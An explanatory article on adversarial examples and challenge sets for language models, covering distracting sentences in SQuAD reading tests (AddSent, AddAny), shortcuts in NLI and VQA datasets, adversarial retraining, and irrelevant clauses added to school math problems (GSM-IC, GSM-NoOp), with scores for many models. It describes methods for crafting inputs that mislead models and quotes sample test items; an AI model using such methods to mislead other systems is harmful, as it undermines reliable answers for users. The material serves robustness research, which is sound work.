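# Adversarial examples and challenge sets for language models: distractors, paraphrases and typos

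## The tasks, the models and what a stress test changes

Adversarial examples and challenge sets test whether a language system has the ability that its benchmark score suggests. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong but people still get it right. A challenge set is a fixed set of test items that probes one ability or weakness. Either is called a stress test if the tester made it by altering ordinary inputs. The alterations are usually small, such as an added sentence, a swapped word, a reworded question or a typing error. Researchers took up such tests in earnest around 2017, when systems had come close to human scores on several standard datasets and nobody could say how much understanding of language those scores reflected.

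### Three tasks and their scores

Reading comprehension is the task of answering a question from a given text. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles for the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*). They paid crowdworkers (people who take on small tasks online) to write questions about a paragraph and highlight each answer in it, so every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of the paragraph. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". They told the workers to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting, presumably because a question that repeats the paragraph's wording can be answered with little more than word matching.

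The simplest score for any of these tasks is accuracy, the share of test items that a model gets right. For spans, the strict version is exact match: the predicted span must be identical to a correct one. The F1 score gives partial credit. Suppose the correct answer is "John Elway" and a model returns "Elway". Precision, the share of predicted words that belong to the correct answer, is 1 out of 1. Recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the prediction contains, is 1 out of 2. F1 combines the two:

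F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

The exact match score for the same prediction is 0. Both scores ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If several people have answered a question, the prediction is compared with each answer and gets the highest F1. A system's F1 is the average over all questions.

People do not reach 100 on this measure. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against the others', they got 77.0 for exact match and 86.8 for F1. The scores fell short mostly because people drew the boundaries of an answer differently ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough"). *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) gives the usual human figure by 2017 as 91.2 F1 and the best system's as 84.7.

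In natural language inference (NLI), also called textual entailment, a system is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open, which is labelled "neutral". *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, the first very large dataset for the task, with 570,152 pairs. The premises were photo captions, and crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction. The two sentences in a pair are assumed to describe the same scene, so "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic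 Ocean", even though two different boats could have sunk.

The captions in SNLI are short and literal, and models soon came within a few points of human accuracy on them. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) therefore introduced MultiNLI, a set of 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English, including telephone calls, travel guides and government reports. ESIM, a strong neural model at the time, scored 86.7% on SNLI and about 72% on MultiNLI, although human annotators agreed with one another about equally well on both. Because the three labels are nearly equally common, always choosing the same one gets about a third of the answers right.

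Visual question answering (VQA) means answering a written question about an image. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) gathered 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" They told the question writers to stump an imaginary smart robot with questions that any person could answer by looking at the photograph. Ten other people then answered each question. A system's answer earns full credit if at least three of the ten gave it, two thirds if two did and one third if only one did.

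### From recurrent networks to prompted models

The systems of 2017 and 2018 first converted each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. Many systems took their embeddings from GloVe, a public collection computed from large amounts of text. A recurrent network then processed the sentence one word at a time, keeping a running summary, so that the numbers for each word reflected the words around it. The systems also used attention, which compares the words of one text with those of another and gives the most weight to the best matches.

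BiDAF, the model in *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016), led the SQuAD rankings when its developers submitted it. According to the survey *Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), BiDAF computes embeddings from both the letters and the whole word, then runs a recurrent network in both directions over the paragraph and the question. It then applies attention from the paragraph to the question and back, passes the result through more recurrent layers, and outputs the most probable answer span. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) divides NLI models into two kinds. Some encoded each sentence separately and compared the results, while others used attention to align the words of the premise with similar words in the hypothesis. Word similarity is a sensible guide to which part of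 a text matters, but a poor guide to whether that part answers the question. Embeddings make this worse, because words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts and so get similar embeddings.

Training methods changed in 2018. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained a large network on unlabelled text, mostly by having it fill in masked words from the context on both sides. They then fine-tuned it, which means they continued training it on the labelled data of one task with a single extra output layer. BERT has no recurrent part and relies entirely on attention (*Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, 2019). It reached 93.2 F1 on SQuAD, above the human score of 91.2 that Jia and Liang had cited a year earlier, and 86.7% on MultiNLI.

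Fine-tuning then became optional. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Its developers at OpenAI gave it each task as a text prompt with an instruction or a few solved examples, without adjusting its parameters. The result depends on the prompt as well as the model. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) reports that simple prompts with no solved examples could match or beat the scores GPT-3 got with examples, and argues that the examples often did not teach the task.

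This history affects how to interpret a failed stress test. A fine-tuned model has adapted to one dataset, including its quirks. A prompted model hasn't been deliberately trained on the dataset, but its training text comes from the web and may contain the benchmark's questions. GPT-3's developers acknowledged this problem for some of their datasets.

### What a held-out score can hide

Developers normally set aside part of a dataset before training and report the model's score on that held-out part. This exposes a model that has only memorised its training items, but it is much less effective at detecting one that relies on a shortcut. A shortcut is a surface cue that lets a model predict the right answer without understanding, and held-out scores can miss it because the cue predicts the answer just as well in the held-out part.

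*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a toy task in which a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the moons are smaller than the stars, and an object's position depends on its kind. A network can therefore classify the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels or by location. Held-out pictures from the same source have the same regularities, so a network's score on them can't be used to determine which rule it has learned. A standard network learned the location rule. Pictures with objects of random size would expose a network that counts white pixels.

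In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) measured shortcuts in the visual question answering (VQA) dataset. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without looking at the image or reading the rest of the question was right 87% of the time. The people who wrote the questions could see the image, so they rarely asked about an object, such as a clock tower, unless the image contained one.

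To weaken these cues, Goyal and colleagues had workers pick, for each question, a second, similar image with a different answer. They then tested models trained on the old data on both the old and the new test items. The best model's score fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. A model that received only the question fell from 48.2% to 41.4%, and the three models that also received the image lost about as much, between 6.1 and 6.8 points. This is consistent with the lost points having come from guessing based on the question alone, although the paired images also look alike and so demand finer vision. Retraining the best model on the same amount of balanced data recovered about two points.

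Drawing test examples from new sources only partly solves the problem. Half of MultiNLI's ten test genres do not occur in its training data, yet ESIM scored 72.1% on those and 72.3% on the familiar ones. Some of this may be sound generalisation, but crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres under much the same instructions, so any habits they had in writing contradictions, for example, would appear in both the familiar and the unfamiliar genres.

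### From pixels to words

The idea of altering test inputs came from work on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a photograph that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to its pixels that would make the network give it a different label of their choice. They found changes too faint for a person to notice, and called the altered images "adversarial examples". Examples made for one network were often also misclassified by another with a different design or different training data.

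A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation and a faster method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average size of m. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n. An image has so many pixels that the sum can change a lot even though no single pixel changes visibly. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Their method computes, for every pixel, the direction that increases the network's error, and moves the pixel by ε in that direction. In their best-known example, ε equals the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and the network classifies a panda as a gibbon.

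Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes because its effects mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly, but it got none right under much fainter adversarial changes. A model can therefore do tolerably on average disturbances and still fail completely on those chosen to fool it. Researchers continue to study this problem in image networks, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

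Text has no equivalent of a change too faint to see. The nearest thing is perhaps a typo, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) mentions as a way to fool text classifiers. But a reader can still see a typo, and it can turn one word into another. A small shift in pixels leaves the content of a picture unchanged, whereas changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Jia and Liang illustrate this with "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which share most of their words but report different events.

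Jia and Liang use this difference to define two opposite faults. An oversensitive model changes its answer when the meaning has not changed, as the image networks do. An overstable model treats two inputs alike even though their meanings differ. In the dogs example, if the premise becomes "Two dogs are running through a meadow", it still entails "There are animals outdoors", so a model that no longer predicts entailment is oversensitive. If the hypothesis becomes "There are animals indoors", the correct label is contradiction, so a model that still predicts entailment is overstable.

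A distractor is added text that does not change the correct answer, so a model that switches its answer after reading one may look oversensitive. When the distractor closely resembles the question, however, Jia and Liang diagnose overstability, meaning that the model cannot tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. The diagnosis matters in practice because correcting one fault can worsen the other. Training a model to keep its answer steady across altered inputs should reduce oversensitivity, but careless alterations may also teach it to overlook words that matter.

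Jia and Liang also set two demands on any such test. The first is validity, meaning that a person must still judge the answer in the key to be correct for the altered input. Pixel changes to an image meet this demand with almost no checking, but someone has to check altered text, since even a good paraphrasing program sometimes changes the meaning. If the right answer changed for a tenth of the altered items but the key stayed the same, a flawless model would lose ten points and look fragile. People also disagree about unaltered items. In the part of SNLI that several annotators labelled, individual labels matched the majority's 89.0% of the time, and all five annotators agreed on only 58% of pairs. A fair comparison is therefore between the model's drop in accuracy on the altered items and people's drop on the same items.

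The second requirement is that the new input stay close to the original. Otherwise any harder exam would count as a stress test, and the tester could not attribute an error to the alteration. The clearest evidence is a flip, a correct prediction that becomes wrong after a label-preserving change (an edit that leaves the correct answer the same). For images, closeness is measured by how far the pixel values have moved. Text has no agreed measure, so test designers set their own limits, such as replacing one word or adding one sentence after an unchanged paragraph.

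## Distracting sentences in reading comprehension: Jia and Liang, 2017

Jia and Liang made their test by adding one sentence to the end of a SQuAD paragraph, leaving the question and correct answer unchanged. One paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. An ensemble of BiDAF models, which pools the predictions of several trained copies, originally gave his name in answer to "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" The ensemble's answer changed to "Jeff Dean" after they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV.", even though this sentence is about a different man, a different number and a game that does not exist.

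### Adversarial accuracy

The procedure that alters a test item is called an adversary. An adversary A takes a paragraph p, a question q and the correct answer a, and returns an altered version of the three. It may also query the model f. With D as the set of test questions and v as the F1 score of the model's answer, Jia and Liang define adversarial accuracy as

Adv(f) = (1 / |D|) × Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

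The sum runs over every question in D, and |D| is the number of questions. Without A, the formula gives the ordinary average F1. Suppose D has two questions and a model answers both perfectly, but a distractor then leads it to a fake answer on one of them. Its ordinary average F1 is 1, and its adversarial accuracy is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5.

Because the adversary A can depend on the model f, two models may face different added sentences for the same question. If the adversary tries several sentences and keeps the most damaging one, the score measures the model's performance on the worst of them, which is a harsher test than averaging over them all.

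### AddSent and AddOneSent

The main adversary, AddSent, generates a grammatical sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. Jia and Liang always put it at the end of the paragraph. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary, but a new first sentence would displace the topic sentence, and a new sentence in the middle could separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

AddSent has four steps, which they illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

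1. Alter the question. AddSent replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between words. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word among the GloVe embeddings that has the same part of speech. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" A sentence that answers this new question shouldn't contradict the answer to the old one. If no word changes, AddSent gives up and returns the original item.
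2. Invent an answer of the same type as the correct one. There are 26 types, each with one stock answer. The stock person is Jeff Dean. The correct answer in the ABC example is a proper noun that the software did not recognise as a name of any particular kind, and the stock answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. Combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
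4. Have people repair and check the sentence. Five crowdworkers independently correct the grammar, which produces up to five versions. Three others remove any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

AddSent then adds each surviving version to the paragraph in turn, runs the model, and keeps the version that produces the worst answer. If no version survives, the item stays unchanged. The tester must run the model a few times per question but needs to see only its answers.

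AddOneSent instead picks one of the surviving versions at random, so it needs no access to the model, and every model gets the same test.

### AddAny and AddCommon

AddAny drops the grammar requirement and searches for any ten words that mislead a given model. It starts with ten random words from the 1,000 most common in a standard collection of English text, then goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position, it draws 20 common words and tries each of them, along with every word in the question, while keeping the other nine words fixed.

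In each trial, AddAny calculates the expected F1 from the probabilities the model assigns to every possible answer. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.7 to the correct answer and 0.3 to one that shares no words with it, the expected F1 is 0.7. A candidate word that lowers this to 0.6 strengthens the attack, even though the model still chooses the correct answer. If AddAny had access only to the chosen answer, most single-word changes would appear to have no effect, and the search would have no basis for choosing between them.

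AddAny keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1, then moves to the next position. It stops as soon as the model's top answer has an F1 of 0. If that hasn't happened after three rounds through all ten positions, AddAny starts four more random sequences and works on all five in parallel for up to three more rounds. With a ten-word question, each sequence takes about 300 queries per round, so attacking one question can take thousands.

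The result is gibberish made largely of words from the question. To test whether those words were essential, Jia and Liang also ran AddCommon, the same search with only the common words as candidates.

### Scores of models and people

Jia and Liang developed the adversaries on four systems, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, a similar model. They then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve other published models that they had not used during development, which addresses the concern that the sentences were tailored to a few designs. They ran AddAny and AddCommon only on the first four because some of the others didn't output probabilities. The scores below are F1 on a random sample of 1,000 SQuAD questions. The AddOneSent averages are calculated from the individual models' scores.

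| Test | Four main models | All sixteen models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddOneSent | 43 | 47 | 89.2 |
| AddAny | 6.7 | not run | not run |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | not run | not run |

All sixteen models scored lower under AddSent. The ReasoNet ensemble, which did best on ordinary questions, fell from 81.1 to 39.4. A model's rank on ordinary questions poorly predicted its rank under AddSent. Dynamic Chunk Reader, second from the bottom on ordinary questions at 69.3, scored 37.8 under AddSent, while the BiDAF ensemble fell from 80.0 to 34.2. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader did best under AddSent, at about 46 each. Jia and Liang suspect that its self-alignment layer, which relates distant parts of the paragraph to one another, helps it collect all the evidence for the right answer.

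AddCommon's 46.1 is perhaps the strangest figure in the table. Adding ten common words with no deliberate link to the question lowered the models' scores by nearly 30 points, although finding those words took a search through many combinations.

Most of the 13.1-point drop in human scores on AddSent seems to come from the scoring rule. AddSent takes the worst result over as many as five versions of an item, and each version was answered by a different group of three crowdworkers, whose majority answer counted. People make occasional mistakes on any text. If each group had a 5% chance of a mistake, the chance that at least one of five made one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even with no distractor in the paragraph. A trained model gives the same answer whenever it gets the same paragraph, so repeated trials don't lower its score in this way.

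AddOneSent is the fairer comparison because it gives people a single altered version, which avoids this problem. People lose 3.4 points on it, and the sixteen models lose about 29.

### Where the wrong answers come from

To isolate the effect of the added sentence, Jia and Liang looked only at questions that were answered correctly without it and incorrectly with it. The model's wrong answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of these cases. For people the figure was 27.3%, so most of their new errors did not come from the distractor.

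They also read 100 of the cases where the added sentence flipped the BiDAF ensemble's answer, to check that the test was valid. Seven of the added sentences had small grammatical faults, and one really did contradict the correct answer, because AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Bad items therefore can't explain a drop of this size. A name had changed in 75 of the 100 sentences, a word had turned into its opposite in 33, and a number or date was different in 17, with some sentences counted more than once. Several of the changes were easy to spot. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

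The BiDAF ensemble was more likely to stay correct when the question was short or shared a run of words with the original paragraph. Of the questions it still got right, 41.5% had at least four consecutive words in common with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of the flips. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes but only 11.8% of its flips. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, which may remove most of the added sentence's resemblance to a short question but leaves plenty of matching words in a long one. Both findings fit a model that tends to answer from whichever sentence looks most like the question.

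Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, trace this reliance on resemblance to the dataset. Most answers in SQuAD are in sentences worded much like the question, so a model that relies on that similarity is rarely wrong in training and isn't pushed to learn a better method. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, add that swapping words with similar embeddings, such as "America" and "Canada", barely changes the network's representation of a sentence. AddSent likewise replaces words with their nearest neighbors in GloVe, which may be part of why it works so well.

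The sentences also lowered the scores of models they weren't chosen for. BiDAF's single version scored 34.3 on the AddSent sentences chosen against it and 40.3 on those chosen against the single Match-LSTM. Both are below its 45.7 on AddOneSent, so a sentence that misleads one model is more likely than a random one to mislead another. AddAny's word lists transferred much less well. BiDAF scored 4.8 on the lists made for it and 57.1 on those made for Match-LSTM. The second score is still 18 points below its ordinary score, but most of AddAny's effect apparently comes from peculiarities of the model it targets. AddAny's 6.7 is best read as a measure of how far a search can lower a model's score, and AddSent is better evidence of a weakness that models share.

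### What retraining taught the models

An obvious remedy is data augmentation, which adds distractors to the training data so that the model is penalized for falling for them. Jia and Liang tried this with BiDAF. They ran only the first three steps of AddSent, making one unpolished sentence per training example, because hiring crowdworkers for the whole training set would have been too expensive. They then trained one copy of BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered examples together, and another on the originals alone for comparison.

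After retraining on altered examples, the model scored 70.4 on AddSent, against 34.8 for the comparison model, and lost less than a point on ordinary questions. To test what it had learned, Jia and Liang wrote a variant called AddSentMod, which uses different fake answers (Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean, for example) and puts the added sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. On this variant the retrained model scored 39.2 and the comparison model 34.3, so most of the gain disappeared. They concluded that the retrained model had learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers.

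AddSentMod changes two things at once, and Wang and Bansal separated them. They used a stronger relative of BiDAF with embeddings from a pretrained language model. AddSentPrepend moves the added sentence to the start and keeps the usual fake answers, and AddSentRandom puts it anywhere in the paragraph. They also wrote a new generator for training data, AddSentDiverse, which inserts the sentence at a random position and takes the fake answer from the correct answers to other SQuAD questions, choosing at random among those of the right type. Distractors made up 20% of the training data in both retrained versions. The F1 scores were:

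| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | AddSentRandom | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent examples | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse examples | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Moving the distractor to the front lowers the AddSent-trained model's score by about 28 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowers it by another five. The model had therefore mainly learned the distractor's position. A model trained with the distractor always in first place also depended on position, scoring 79.81 when the test put it first and 60.22 when it came last. AddSentDiverse removes both the position and fake-answer cues, and the model trained on it does about equally well wherever the distractor goes.

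That is a real improvement, but all four adversarial tests in the table alter the question in the same way, so they can't show that the model would resist other kinds of distractors. Wang and Bansal also marked for the model which words in the question and paragraph are synonyms or antonyms. This raised the AddSent score to 78.91 and recovered the point lost on ordinary questions. The same caution applies here, because the markings come from WordNet, which is also where AddSent gets its antonyms. Without distractors in training, the markings hardly helped (44.60 against 42.45), presumably because ordinary SQuAD did too little to train the model to use them.

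Later retraining experiments support the view that variety matters. *Power in Numbers* (2024) tested ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained model. After training with one distractor at the end of each paragraph, the model scored below 35 F1 when the test added two or more. When the test put distractors at the start, it scored below 26, worse than the same model without such training. Training with four or five distractors per paragraph raised it above 75 on every test with distractors at the end and above 70 on most tests with distractors at the start. *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (2020) reports that retraining raised the score of RoBERTa-base, another pretrained model, from 45.31 to 79.44 on a test with several varied distractors but lowered its score on ordinary SQuAD questions by 2.34 points.

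The adversarial training method that Goodfellow and colleagues devised for images has helped less with this problem. The version for text slightly changes the numbers inside the network during training, without changing the words. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) found that this improved ordinary scores but was not an effective defence against AddSent. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) reported that a newer version gained 3.8 points for BERT-base and 0.8 for a stronger model. The limited benefit is perhaps to be expected, since such training addresses oversensitivity, while AddSent mostly exposes overstability.

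### Pretrained models on the same sentences

All sixteen models that Jia and Liang tested in 2017 predate BERT. New designs without pretraining brought modest gains at first. Wang and Bansal cite an F1 of 51.4 on AddSent for FusionNet, and *QANet* (2018) describes its model as on a par with Mnemonic Reader. Pretraining raised scores much more. The table gives F1 on the 2017 distractor sentences for models that were not trained on distractors.

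| Model | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 | Jia and Liang |
| BERT-base | not given | 51.0 | 63.4 | *QAInfomax* (2019) |
| BERT-base | 87 | 64 | 72 | Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* |
| BERT-base | not given | 65.7 | 74.3 | *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* |
| XLNet-base | 89 | 69 | 77 | Bowman |
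| RoBERTa-large | 92.4 | 77.7 | not given | *Look Within or Look Beyond?* (2025) |
| DeBERTa-large | not given | 86.5 | 89.1 | *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* |

Bowman collected his figures to complain that researchers were still citing the 2017 result as evidence about "current" systems. The error rate on AddSent had already halved by 2019, from 61% for the ReasoNet ensemble to 31% for XLNet-base. He argues that understating what systems can do damages researchers' credibility and leaves people unprepared for what the systems will be able to do. He was right on the facts, as DeBERTa-large's 89.1 on AddOneSent is practically the same as the 89.2 that people had scored.

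The exact figures are less reliable than the trend. BERT-base appears three times in the table, and its AddSent scores differ by almost 15 points. Differences in training may explain some of that gap, and so may differences in scoring. *QAInfomax* follows the original rule, under which only the worst version of each item counts. A study that averages over all the versions would get higher scores from the same model.

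A student project, *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026), shows another way a score can mislead. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh tested ELECTRA-base, a larger version of ELECTRA-Small, and got an exact match of 68.90% on AddSent. Training it on a mixture that included AddSent examples raised this to 88.43%, and a further technique aimed at confusions between names raised it to 89.89%. They describe this as closing 94.9% of the gap to ordinary questions. But they trained and tested on the same kind of distractor, as in the experiment where BiDAF rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and they report no test with the sentence in another place or with other fake answers. The AddSent items also come from SQuAD's development set, which they used to measure the score on ordinary questions. The model may therefore have seen some of the test questions and answers during training,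 which could explain why that score also rose, from 85.46% to 90.73%.

### Large language models

There is less evidence on large language models, but size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Look Within or Look Beyond?* fine-tuned OPT-13B on 1,000 examples. The model scored 78.56 F1 on ordinary questions and 63.68 on AddSent. This drop of about 15 points was similar to that of the far smaller RoBERTa-large.

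Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, compared fine-tuned models with a prompted one on more than 9,000 SQuAD questions, using a toolkit's version of AddSentDiverse. A GPT-3.5 model with three solved examples in its prompt fell from 89.64 to 68.04 F1. Fine-tuned BERT fell from 87.09 to 32.47, and fine-tuned DeBERTa from 93.69 to 46.44. GPT-3.5 therefore scored more than 20 points above DeBERTa on the altered passages, despite scoring lower on the originals. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning on SQuAD trains a model to look for the answer in the sentence that most resembles the question, and GPT-3.5 had less exposure to that pattern. GPT-3.5 was also much larger, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. The toolkit generates its sentences automatically, and some may contradict the correct answer, so these scores aren't comparable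 with those on sentences that crowdworkers had checked.

The most recent large language models with a published result on the original test appear to be Meta's Llama 3 family. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It compares ordinary SQuAD with two harder sets, Jia and Liang's and one whose questions people wrote with a model in the loop, and reports that performance on the adversarial sets is "substantially lower". The results appear in a chart without exact scores, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Memorised SQuAD questions could inflate the ordinary score and widen the gap, but Meta estimated that overlap with the training data added nothing to the SQuAD results.

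Nobody appears to have published a score on these sentences for a large language model released in 2025 or 2026. A high score would be hard to interpret, because the sentences have been public since 2017 and may be in the training data. Recent tests add distractors to other material, such as mathematics problems, questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and medical exams.

*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) used whole fake paragraphs that lead to a wrong answer through a believable chain of facts. On 250 questions, GPT-4's F1 score fell by 7.2 points with two such paragraphs and by 14.1 points, from 91.1 to 77.0, with four. GPT-4 was the most resistant of the models tested. Self-consistency, which means having a model answer several times and taking the most common answer, helped the weaker Llama 2 models only a little.

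The medical test, *EXCISE* (2026), comes closest to the 2017 design. Each distractor promotes one particular wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and reviewers checked a sample of 100 questions for whether the inserted sentence changed the correct option. Like AddOneSent and AddSent together, the test separates the effect of adding any distractor from the effect of choosing a strong one. Compared with a random distractor, selecting which wrong option to promote lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and selecting the wording lowered it further, by between 3.5 and 6.1 points at each step. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and the result may not hold for the largest ones.

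## Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems given to language models

A distractor in a mathematics problem usually contains a number that the model can wrongly use in the calculation, whereas one in a reading test contains a wrong answer that the model can copy. From 2023, researchers added such sentences to problems from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school problems that need only the four basic operations. They tested prompted large language models on the altered problems instead of fine-tuned ones.

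### GSM-IC: one added sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built GSM-IC from 100 GSM8K problems by inserting one irrelevant sentence before the final question. Their templates vary three things. The sentence either stays on the problem's topic or changes the subject, for example to a shoe size. It mentions a relative or neighbor of someone in the problem, or else a stranger. Its number is either within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution, or far outside that range. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and left the answers unchanged. They tested models on a sample of 4,000 of the 58,052 items that these combinations produced.

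In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, and the model must work out how much she will spend on soap in a year. She needs 12 / 2 = 6 bars, which cost $48. A model got this right with a chain-of-thought prompt, which shows it a solved example with the steps written out. Shi and colleagues then added that Maria's neighbor buys a new shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With the same kind of prompt, the model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. With a least-to-most prompt, which has the model break the problem into smaller questions, its solution used 10 months as the life of a bar of soap and gave an answer of $960.

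The table shows the percentage accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. The instruction in the last column was "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions."

| Prompt | Original problems | With an irrelevant sentence | With the sentence and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 |
| Solution written as a program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 |
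| "Let's think step by step", no solved example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 |

The choice of problems probably exaggerates these drops a little. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of the prompting methods had solved, and a model that was right partly by luck will lose points on any altered version. Their most dramatic result is that Codex, with the chain-of-thought prompt, solved every altered version of only 6 of the 100 problems. But each problem had about 40 versions in the sample, so occasional slips would lower this figure, much as they probably lowered people's scores on AddSent.

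As with AddSent, distractors that resembled the original were more effective. With the chain-of-thought prompt, accuracy was 63.1% when the sentence stayed on topic and 80.7% when it didn't. The size of the number mattered less (70.2% against 74.6%). Even off-topic sentences lowered Codex's accuracy by about 14 points, although a neighbor's shoe size, for example, clearly doesn't affect the price of a fairground ride.

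Self-consistency helped far more than the instruction. With 20 answers per problem, it raised chain-of-thought accuracy on the altered problems to 88.1%, compared with 96.0% on the originals. At least one of Codex's 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of the altered problems, so the model could solve nearly all of them, but not reliably.

### GSM-NoOp: clauses that seem to matter

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, made the irrelevant material harder to recognize. They turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with variable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. For a further set, GSM-NoOp, they added statements that seem relevant but require no operation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is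 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 with or without that clause, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

All 25 models scored lower on GSM-NoOp than on the same templates without the clause. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Without the clause | With the clause | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
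| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 |
| Gemma2-27B-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

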